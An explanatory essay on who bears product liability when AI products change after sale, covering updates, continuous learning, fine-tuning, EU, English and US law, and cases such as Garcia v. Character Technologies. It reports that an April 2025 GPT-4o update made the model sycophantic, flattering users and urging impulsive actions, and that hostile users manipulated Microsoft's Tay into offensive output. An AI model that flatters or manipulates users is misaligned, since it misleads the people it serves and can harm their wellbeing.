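# Who bears liability when an AI product changes its own behavior after sale

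## How AI products change after sale and how product liability works

Product liability law makes those who supply a product pay for damage that its defects cause. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law entitles people to expect. The modern rules took shape in the United States in the 1960s and in Europe in 1985, when a product was usually a solid object that left the factory finished. Many AI products are never finished, because their makers send them new software over the internet, business customers alter them, and some adapt to whoever uses them.

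A product can therefore be safe when sold and dangerous later. Suppose a family buys a cleaning robot that reliably stops when a child crosses its path. Two years later, after a dozen software changes and a long time adjusting to the house, it fails to stop and breaks a toddler's wrist. No part has broken, nobody has tampered with the robot, and an engineer testing it on the day of sale would not have found this behaviour. Deciding who should pay first requires finding out what changed.

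### Five ways behaviour changes

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers fit this function to data, a process called training, instead of writing out the instructions for a task. A product's behaviour depends on its weights and may also depend on stored data about its user, its settings (in a chatbot, these include a system prompt, a set of standing written instructions), and inputs from sensors and outside services.

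| Change after sale | What physically changes | Who can usually see it | Who can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's update | Weights, program code or settings, in every unit that receives it | The manufacturer; the owner, if the manufacturer announces it | The manufacturer, if it kept the old version; sometimes the owner, by declining the update |
| Retraining on data from all units in use | Weights, which reach the units as an update | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
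| Continuous learning or stored memory in one unit | That unit's weights or stored data | The owner, from its behaviour; the manufacturer, if the unit sends back records | The owner, if there is a reset; the manufacturer, if it can switch learning off remotely |
| Fine-tuning or reconfiguration by a customer | The weights of the customer's version, or its settings | The customer; the manufacturer, if the model runs on its servers | The customer; the manufacturer, if it hosts the model |
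| Change in connected services or surroundings | Inputs, while the model stays the same | Whoever runs the service or looks after the machine and the premises | The same people, by repair or correction |

An update is a change to a product's software that the manufacturer, or someone it authorises, supplies after sale. In machines that move, an update that is sound in itself can still go wrong on a particular machine. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a fleet of robots that open laboratory vials. New weights have to match the controller code, the units in which the model expresses a movement, and each robot's camera calibration. If a robot has new weights but still reads commands by the old convention, a useful correction can become an unintended movement. Average results for the fleet may improve while robots with one version of the gripper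 get worse.

Retraining on data from the whole fleet also ends in an update, but the data comes from users. *Physical AI* describes a process in which robots record successes, failures and human takeovers. Developers look for gaps in ability, retrain the model offline, test it on new and old tasks, and release it if it passes. Testing on old tasks matters because a model that learns new patterns can lose what it knew before, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a robot that has learned to handle rugs might get worse at noticing children. *Physical AI* recommends keeping earlier versions so that developers can go back to them, but this is not evidence that manufacturers do so.

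In continuous learning, a system changes its own behaviour using data it collects in use, without a new release. Two robots that start out identical can behave differently after a year in different homes. Fernández Llorca and colleagues thought regulators were unlikely to allow this where it could cause physical harm, because a safety certificate covers one version of a system. They also pointed to a preliminary consensus against it in vehicle regulation. Their argument is weaker for stored memory. When a chatbot keeps notes on its user, those notes become part of the model's input, so its answers change even though its weights are still the ones the developer tested.

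A business customer can also change an AI product after sale. The deployer, the business or person who puts the product to use, often fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new data. A company that downloads a model's weights can retrain them on its own computers, where the original developer cannot see the changes or recall the model. Reconfiguration can range from rewriting a system prompt to fitting a robot arm with a new hand, which changes what the arm can grip and how hard it presses.

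Even a frozen model can begin to behave differently. Image-recognition systems may fail to recognise familiar objects in new lighting or against new backgrounds, and a navigation system depends on traffic data that someone else may supply. Hardware also changes. Gripping pads wear, camera mounts loosen and motors run hot, so the same command then has a different physical result. *Physical AI* warns against treating retraining as a cure-all for these hardware problems, because a model can learn to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. Restoring old software would not fix the hardware either, and it cannot undo physical damage such as a spilled sample.

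### Two documented cases

The five kinds of change overlap in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The fullest record is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

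OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model again by having it write responses, scoring them with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. For the April version, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Users' stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

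The pre-release tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model over 24 and 25 April. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

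OpenAI acknowledged that overly agreeable behaviour like ChatGPT's can raise safety concerns, including for mental health. But its account describes no particular injury, so the episode is weak evidence of who would have won a lawsuit. It is better evidence of who controlled the product, because OpenAI made the change, detected the problem and reversed the change in under a week, while users could do little except notice the difference.

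A much older example of a product that learned from its users is Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft released it on Wednesday 23 March 2016 and had apologised for it by that Friday. Tay talked with people on Twitter in the style of a 19-year-old woman and, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, used their replies to refine its conversational model. Microsoft advertised this as a feature, promising on Tay's website that it would get smarter and more personal the more people chatted with it. Hostile users got it to produce racist and sexist messages within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

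Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee the abuse. *Tay*, Dave Lee's report for the BBC, noted that Peter Lee did not explain exactly what weakness the users had exploited, so outsiders cannot say how much of the output came from altered weights and how much from stored phrases. That uncertainty would matter a good deal in court. Tay's messages were offensive, but a product liability claim requires damage the law recognises, typically an injury or harm to property.

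### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The claimant has to show what a careful manufacturer would have done and that the defendant did less. With the cleaning robot, the parties would dispute whether the maker was careless in designing, testing, updating or monitoring it.

Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. The American version spread from Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a statement of the law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The institute endorsed the section in 1965, and the vast majority of states adopted it. Under the section, as quoted in CALI's American casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably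 dangerous" to the user is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". Europe followed with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or the 1985 Directive. Its preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly.

Neither rule makes a manufacturer pay for every accident. Article 4 of the 1985 Directive requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. American claimants carry much the same burden. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, illustrates this limit on liability with a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop. Nothing suggested that his car had malfunctioned, and people can be hurt by products that work as they should. European lawyers also use "strict liability" for certain dangerous activities, where the victim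 need only show that the danger came about. Product liability is narrower because the victim must still show a defect.

American law recognizes three kinds of product defect, set out in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of 1998. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a badly soldered sensor in one robot out of thousands. A product has a design defect if it is not reasonably safe because it omits a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. Every robot of the model would share that defect. A product has a warning defect if it is not reasonably safe because it omits reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced or avoided such a risk.

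How strict the liability is depends on the kind of defect. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the Restatement (Third) kept strict liability for manufacturing defects and applied a lower "reasonably safe" standard to design and warning defects. Those two kinds involve questions about foreseeable risk and reasonable alternatives, which bring the inquiry close to negligence again.

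The choice of category can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, which CALI reproduces, the rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup truck came apart and the driver hit two parked cars. He blamed the crash on the axle failure, but Ford said the crash had caused it. A jury awarded him $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had not required him to show that the truck departed from Ford's specifications or planned output. The court added that he also had to show that the truck was defective when it left the manufacturer.

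### Why the law looked to the moment of sale

Both bodies of law include the Texas court's last condition. Section 402A applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a product is defective if it has one of the three defects "at the time of sale or distribution", and the title of the first chapter refers to that time. A separate chapter covers liability that does not depend on a defect at sale, such as liability for failing to warn customers of a danger the seller learns about afterwards.

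The 1985 Directive uses the phrase "put into circulation" for the corresponding moment and attaches several rules to it:

- A court judging what safety people were entitled to expect considers the time when the producer put the product into circulation, and a better product that appears later does not by itself make the old one defective.
- The producer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at that time.
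- The producer also escapes by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.
- The right to compensation ends ten years after the producer put the actual item into circulation, unless the injured person has already sued.

The preamble justifies the ten-year limit on the grounds that products age, safety standards rise and science advances, so it would be unreasonable to hold a producer liable indefinitely. A more practical reason supports the other rules: the handover date is usually easy to establish, and control of the product passes from maker to owner at that point. Until the product leaves the factory, the maker chooses the materials, sets the design and can inspect the result. Afterwards, the owner decides how to use it, who repairs it and when to throw it away.

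A kettle fits this scheme well. If its handle snaps after two years and someone is scalded, the plastic may have been too weak from the start, in which case the defect existed at sale. Otherwise the likely explanations are wear, misuse or a bad repair. An expert can examine the broken handle, and an unused kettle from the same batch will show what the maker originally sold.

The robot's maker may have kept changing the robot throughout those two years. If one of the maker's updates caused the robot's failure to stop, the defect did not exist at the time of sale, and the maker could use that as a defence on a literal reading of the 1985 Directive. It would be odd for a manufacturer to escape liability by showing that it introduced the danger after the sale.

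Liability is harder to settle when the robot changes through its own learning. The family could argue that a robot able to learn to hit children was badly designed from the start, so the defect existed at the time of sale. The maker could reply that the learning method was sound and that the robot learned something nobody intended during two years in an unusual house. Examining an unused robot from the same batch would not settle the matter, because that robot has learned nothing. Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that it would be very difficult for a claimant to prove that such a defect existed when the system left its provider.

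The EU cited new technologies, including AI, as a reason for replacing its 1985 product liability rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it.

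## Which law applies, and whether software counts as a product

The family with the cleaning robot can rely on product liability law only if a product hurt their child. The robot is plainly a product, and its software is part of it. A chatbot opened in a web browser is harder to classify, and the EU, England and the United States each treat it differently.

When a case involves more than one country, the court must first decide which of these laws applies. English courts and those of most EU countries use the EU's Rome II Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit. Under Rome II, the law of the country where the injured person lives usually applies, provided the product was on sale there. Seven EU countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, instead apply a 1973 Hague convention on product liability, and Denmark is outside Rome II. In the United States, each state has its own rules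 for choosing the law.

### The EU's definition

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, leaves products that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026 under the 1985 Directive. However, a large enough update may turn such a product into a new one. Article 4 defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files, such as the design file that a 3D printer follows.

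The article does not mention the internet. That detail comes from the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a directive's binding articles. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed through a network or the cloud, or supplied as "software-as-a-service". The recital lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers. Software supplied free of charge also counts if the supply is part of a commercial activity.

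The 2024 Directive also treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer controls it. The examples in recital 17 include live traffic data for a navigation system and a voice assistant that operates other devices. If the cleaning robot needed such a service to map its route, a dangerous error in the map could therefore make the robot defective. Internet access is not a component, because manufacturers cannot control it, but a robot that becomes dangerous whenever the connection drops could still be defective.

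The directive does not cover other services, information, or free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. For example, a volunteer might publish free obstacle-recognition code that the robot's maker builds into the robot. If the code is defective, the injured family can claim against the maker but not the volunteer. The software exclusion does not apply if the supplier charges money, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for more than security and compatibility.

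It is less clear how a court would treat a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, since its purpose is commercial. Weights released without source code may also fall outside the recital's description of open-source software, which requires openly shared source code.

### When a chatbot's answer is only information

Recital 13 of the directive excludes information from the definition of a product, and a chatbot's output is mostly text. If every answer counted only as information, the directive would nominally cover chatbots but rarely help people they harmed.

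The leading case is *Krone*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2021 under the 1985 Directive. An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for pain and told readers to leave it on for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not a characteristic of the printed paper.

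The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) adapts these facts to AI. The institute is an independent organisation of lawyers and scholars, and its opinion does not bind courts. In its first example, a social media platform's software shows a user someone else's post containing the mistaken recipe. The institute would treat the post like the newspaper column. If the software instead writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the treatment time wrong, the institute would hold the platform liable as manufacturer of a defective AI system, because generating the recipe is what the software is for. It would also hold the platform liable if the software had learned to pick the recipe with the longest treatment time, even though a person wrote that recipe.

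This distinction fits the reasoning in *Krone*. A newspaper is the same physical object whatever advice it prints, whereas a chatbot's tendency to produce dangerous advice is a characteristic of the software. But it may seem arbitrary for the same wrong sentence to lead to strict liability when a chatbot composes it and not when a book prints it, since the reader believes it and acts on it either way. Some cases will also be mixed, such as when a chatbot copies a sentence from a web page into an otherwise original answer. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this.

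### The European Law Institute's three routes to liability

The directive excludes services as well as information, and many online offerings look like services. The European Law Institute describes three ways a claim about a chatbot or social media platform could still succeed.

The simplest is to show that the offering itself is software that the provider supplies for others to use. The institute compares someone who buys a car with someone who takes a taxi. The buyer uses a product, while the passenger receives a service from a company that uses one. To decide who is using a piece of software, the institute would ask:

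- who chose this software for the task instead of some other means;
- who decides when and how often to run it;
- who enters the prompts, commands or other data;
- who is mainly responsible for checking the output.

For a companion chatbot, the answer to all of these is usually the person talking to it, so the institute classifies the chatbot as a product. The same software can have a different status depending on who is sued. If a hospital's AI system misses a cancer, the system is a product in the patient's claim against its developer, but the hospital's reading of the result is a service.

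These criteria leave out who runs and maintains the software. The institute acknowledges that machine learning and cloud servers blur the line between products and services. A chatbot's provider keeps the model on its own servers and can change it overnight. This continuing control makes the chatbot resemble a service, but it cannot be enough to make it one, because recital 13 expressly includes software that runs on the supplier's servers as a product.

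A service provider may still be liable for defective software that it built to deliver the service. The institute bases this argument on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment about a kidney transplant. A Danish hospital prepared a defective fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and the fluid ruined a kidney when another hospital run by the same authority used it. The Court of Justice allowed product liability even though nobody had sold the fluid. By analogy, a social media company could be liable as the manufacturer of the algorithm that selects its users' posts. The argument would fail against a company that used another firm's algorithm. In a 2011 case about a heated mattress that burned a patient during surgery, the court held that the directive did not cover a hospital that had used someone else's product. The institute also doubts whether *Veedfald* applies when software and service are as closely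 interwoven as they are on a social media platform.

The last possibility is to treat the app as the product. An app on a phone is clearly software, and the online service behind it might count as a component, because the app cannot perform its functions without it. A dangerous service would then make the app defective. The institute itself asks whether this is too far-fetched, since this reading would make a vast platform a component of a small program.

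All three arguments concern only whether the directive applies, so the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case. Claims in contract or negligence remain available under national law.

### National laws in December 2026

A directive obliges EU countries to put its rules into their own laws, in this case by 9 December 2026. Germany has done so. The federal government's February bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), proposed the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, for 8 October. A press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill passed that week. The Act was officially published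 on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian business owner's article on the reform. It covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), which was written for German consumers.

Austria is behind in implementing the 2024 Directive. Januschewsky found that the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and that public consultation closed on 12 November. By 4 December the government had still not introduced a bill. The delay affects the timing of the law more than its content, because Article 3 forbids countries to make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless the directive allows it.

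Until Austria implements the directive, its courts have to apply its Product Liability Act of 1988, which covers movable physical things and energy. Suppose someone in Vienna buys a new cloud-based AI app in January 2027 and a defect in it injures them. Once the deadline for implementing the directive has passed, an Austrian judge must interpret national law in line with it as far as possible, but may not contradict the words of the statute. The judge would struggle to read "physical" as including a cloud-based app. The injured person could not rely on the directive itself either, because a directive that a country has not implemented cannot impose obligations on a private company.

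The injured person might sue Austria instead. Since *Francovich* (1991), the Court of Justice has required countries to compensate people for losses caused by a failure to implement a directive meant to give them rights. Missing the deadline altogether is a serious enough breach to qualify. The person would still have to show that the delay caused the loss, perhaps by proving that a claim against the app's maker would have succeeded under the directive. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, can also take a late country to court and ask for a fine. Austria's law might still fill the gap even if it passes late, because the draft covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

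That date also closes a gap in the directive's wording. Article 2 applies the new rules to products that reach the market after 9 December, while Article 21 keeps the old rules for products that reached it before 9 December. Read literally, neither covers a product that first goes on sale on 9 December.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue for negligence and similar wrongs under national law. These claims matter when the defendant is not a manufacturer, such as a company that used a sound AI system carelessly. The directive would have eased the requirements for proving fault and causation and let courts order the disclosure of evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

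The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributed this to disagreement among those involved and to calls for simpler digital regulation. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. By then, Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Some committee members still wanted common European rules, as Verfassungsblog (2025) noted.

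Each side accused the other of creating a patchwork of national laws. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the proposed directive would have led to fragmented rules, as reported in IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the file, replied that dropping it left Europe with 27 different national systems, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Both had a point, since countries would have implemented the directive in their own ways, but without it they do not share even a minimum standard. A regulation would avoid the fragmentation Virkkunen described because it applies directly in every EU country, and CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) argued for one instead.

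The dispute returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and AI companies should answer for harm as the charger's manufacturer would. She wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems.

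The phone charger is not the best example for van Sparrentak's case, because the 2024 Directive already makes AI manufacturers liable without fault when a defect injures someone. Her argument is stronger for harm the directive does not cover, such as discrimination, and for harm caused by careless users of AI. Kokalari does not fully answer this argument, because the AI Act imposes duties on companies but gives injured people no general right to compensation, and parts of it are not yet in force. Parliament cannot revive the proposal alone, since only the Commission can introduce proposals.

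### England's definition and the Law Commission's review

Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the 1985 Directive, still applies in England after Brexit. The EU's new directive does not change the Act. Section 1 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components and raw materials. Section 45 adds that goods include substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles. Neither section mentions software.

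The robot counts as goods, so it is defective if its software makes it dangerous. The question is harder when software reaches the user without any physical object. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a dispute over faulty software for calculating local taxes, a Court of Appeal judge thought that a disk carrying a program was goods but that the program alone was not. If the same reasoning applied to the 1987 Act, an injured person's rights could depend on whether the program came on a disk or as a download, even though it would be equally dangerous either way.

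Later authorities do not settle whether software is a product under the 1987 Act either, because none of them interprets that Act. They are only evidence of how judges and legislators classify software. In *Computer Associates v Software Incubator* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that downloaded software was not goods under rules that protect sales agents. The UK Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. Parliament had already put "digital content" in a category separate from goods in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which governs consumers' rights against businesses that sell to them. Someone injured by a cloud chatbot in England would be wise to claim in negligence as well, because negligence does not require a product.

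The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published proposals on product liability on 8 October 2026. Its review also covers manufacturers' defences and presumptions that would help claimants prove a defect. The Commission normally consults the public before making final recommendations, and the government then decides whether to put a bill before Parliament. Until an Act passes, English courts must apply the 1987 definition of a product.

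### The United States before *Garcia*

American product liability is mostly state law, so the answer can differ from state to state. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. The European Law Institute explains that the Restatement also lets courts include other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

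American courts, like those in Europe, have long separated products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court said charts differ from the book because they are technical tools for navigation, like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

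Courts have not always accepted that suggestion. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial, after a released man allegedly killed her son. Another federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2023 a federal judge in California took a narrower approach to thousands of claims against social media companies, asking whether each feature, such as parental controls or age checks, was similar enough to a physical product or was a matter of ideas and content.

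A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable to a young user, known in court as K.G.M., for harm from their platforms. The European Law Institute describes this as a verdict on "defective and/or negligent design" and failure to warn. The verdict is weak evidence that a platform is a product, because a negligent design claim can succeed even if the platform is not a product.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online companies another defence. This federal law stops courts from treating them as the publisher of what other people post. Courts disagree on whether it covers algorithms that select and recommend those posts. The defence is weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own model generates the answers.

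### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, where users chat with AI versions of fictional people. Garcia alleged, among other things, that the app's makers were negligent, that they failed to warn of its dangers, and that its design was defective, in part because it lacked a proper check on users' ages.

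Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that Garcia's complaint was really about words and ideas, which product liability does not cover. It also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and on its users' right to receive speech.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from ideas or expression within it. For instance, the alleged lack of an age check was a defect in the app regardless of what its characters said. On free speech, she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

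Judge Conway decided only that Garcia's claims could go forward, which is less than many accounts of the ruling suggest. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She did not find the app defective, or decide whether a single harmful answer could be a defect when nothing else about the app was wrong. The European Law Institute would go further on that last point, since it treats software's answers as part of how the product works.

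No higher court will review her reasoning in this case, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had brought similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but it does not bind them. Similar questions could come up in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case in which parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide.

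### Proposals for a national American rule

Congress could settle the matter by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express promise about the product. Developers could also face strict liability for unreasonably dangerous systems. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The European Law Institute still listed the bill as pending in June 2026. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

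The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. According to the European Law Institute, the project's advisers discussed a second preliminary draft in June 2026 that covers the line between products and services. A preliminary draft is not the American Law Institute's official position, and even a finished text would not bind courts. But judges may well look to its conclusions on software, as they did to Section 402A.

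## Who made the change and who controlled it

The robot is a product, so the family can sue its manufacturer. The manufacturer may reply that the robot was safe when new and that something went wrong later. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on who made the change and who controlled it.

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sums up the 2024 Directive's approach as "liability follows control". A manufacturer that can still rewrite a product's software wirelessly controls how safely the product behaves, so Wagner thinks it should pay for the resulting accidents.

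### What counts as control

Under Article 4(5) of the EU directive, a manufacturer has control if it makes a change itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's change. This covers adding components, supplying updates and modifying the product. A manufacturer also has control if it is able to supply updates, directly or through another company, even if it never does.

The definition of control in the Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, did not include the mere ability to supply updates. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, attributes the changes to amendments from the Council, which represents national governments.

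A manufacturer can consent through the way it presents its product. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television presented as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the manufacturers of the television and the app are both liable. But under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

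Treating the ability to supply updates as control causes a problem when someone else tampers with a product. Suppose a repair shop installs its own obstacle-detection software on the robot without asking the manufacturer. The manufacturer can still send the robot updates, so on a literal reading the shop's change is within the manufacturer's control. Article 8(2) imposes a manufacturer's liability on people who substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Since almost every connected product can receive updates, the literal reading would mean that Article 8(2) rarely applied to connected products.

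Recital 50 supports a narrower reading because it links control over software to supplying it or consenting to its supply. Courts could therefore look for consent when a particular change caused the harm, and use the ability to supply updates to decide how long the manufacturer remains responsible for the product. No court has yet considered the point.

### Control over the five kinds of change

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Under Article 11(2), it loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, namely software, a connected service, missing safety updates or a substantial modification.

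A manufacturer's own update is the simplest case. Retraining on data from all units is similar, because the manufacturer chooses the data, trains the model and distributes it. For example, users supplied some of the ratings behind the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI decided to train on them.

Continuous learning is a harder case because nobody at the company changed the robot that learned a dangerous behavior in one family's house. The family can still point out that the company supplied the learning algorithm. Under Recital 50, manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise later from machine-learning algorithms within their control. The company could also have sent an update to correct the behavior or switch off the learning, and Izquierdo Grau considers this power to correct the crucial reason for holding a manufacturer liable.

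Article 7(2)(c) of the directive refers to "any ability to continue to learn", whatever the type of AI. Izquierdo Grau would apply this provision only to generative AI, on the ground that other systems do not change after sale. But many generative models keep the same weights throughout their use, and other systems can keep learning after sale, such as a cleaning robot that learns the layout of a house.

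Suppose the company shuts down its update service in 2031 and the robot learns something dangerous in 2032. The company could argue from recital 19 that the robot left its control when the updates stopped. The family would answer that the company had built the learning algorithm into the robot, which is control under the first half of Article 4(5). The family has the better argument, because the software that caused the harm is still the software the company supplied. The same reasoning would cover a robot that never had an internet connection. The family's case would be weaker if their only complaint were that the company had stopped sending updates. Even then, the directive leaves open whether a company that could restart its service has lost the ability to supply updates.

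A change in a connected service is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies the service or consents to its connection. Worn wheels and new lighting are neither software nor a connected service, so the manufacturer may keep the later-defect defence even if it can still send updates. The family might then argue that the robot was defective from the start because its software could not handle ordinary wear.

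A customer's fine-tuning can fall on either side of the line, depending on consent and on how much the customer changes.

### When a change creates a new product

EU law treats some changes as large enough to create a new product. Article 4(18) calls these substantial modifications and refers first to product safety law. If the safety rules for a type of product set a threshold, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change has to meet both parts of this test:

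- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee that change in its initial risk assessment.
- It raises the risk, introduces a new hazard or alters the kind of hazard the product poses.

Recital 39 describes the test more loosely, so that a change in the product's risk profile would be enough by itself. The article prevails.

An update that lets the cleaning robot climb stairs would change what it can do and create a risk that it falls on someone. The updated robot would be a new product unless the manufacturer had already assessed stair-climbing. An update that improves the robot's handling of rugs but makes it worse at detecting children is a harder case. It increases the risk, but the parties could disagree about whether it changes the robot's "performance" or only makes the robot perform badly.

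That argument may not arise for consumer products covered by the EU's General Product Safety Regulation. Ampovska explains in *From user to manufacturer* that a change is substantial under Article 13 of that regulation if the initial risk assessment did not foresee it, it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and consumers did not make it, or have it made, for their own use. The change does not have to affect the product's performance, purpose or type.

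The threshold is lower for medical devices. Under Article 16 of the Medical Devices Regulation, anyone who modifies a device takes on the manufacturer's obligations if the change may affect the device's compliance, even if it turns out not to. Ampovska argues that a hospital could become a manufacturer under the 2024 Directive by overriding an AI device's safety settings or adding unauthorised components. But Article 16 does not use the term "substantial modification", so a court might apply the directive's own two-part test instead.

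Under recital 40, continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as new from the moment of the change. That moment is easy to identify for an update, but not for a robot that has adjusted its behavior slightly every night for two years.

Learning may also fail the test if the manufacturer foresaw it. Any company that sells a learning robot expects it to adapt, but the article requires the manufacturer to have foreseen "that change", which suggests that a general statement about adaptation is not enough. If the company had assessed the risk of the robot learning to move faster in empty hallways, a robot that did so would probably remain the same product, but one that learned to push past obstacles might not.

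### When a customer who fine-tunes becomes a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Wagner points out that this excludes private owners, because both steps require commercial activity. A hobbyist who modifies a pickup truck and then sells it is liable only under national law, while a professional tuner is liable under the directive.

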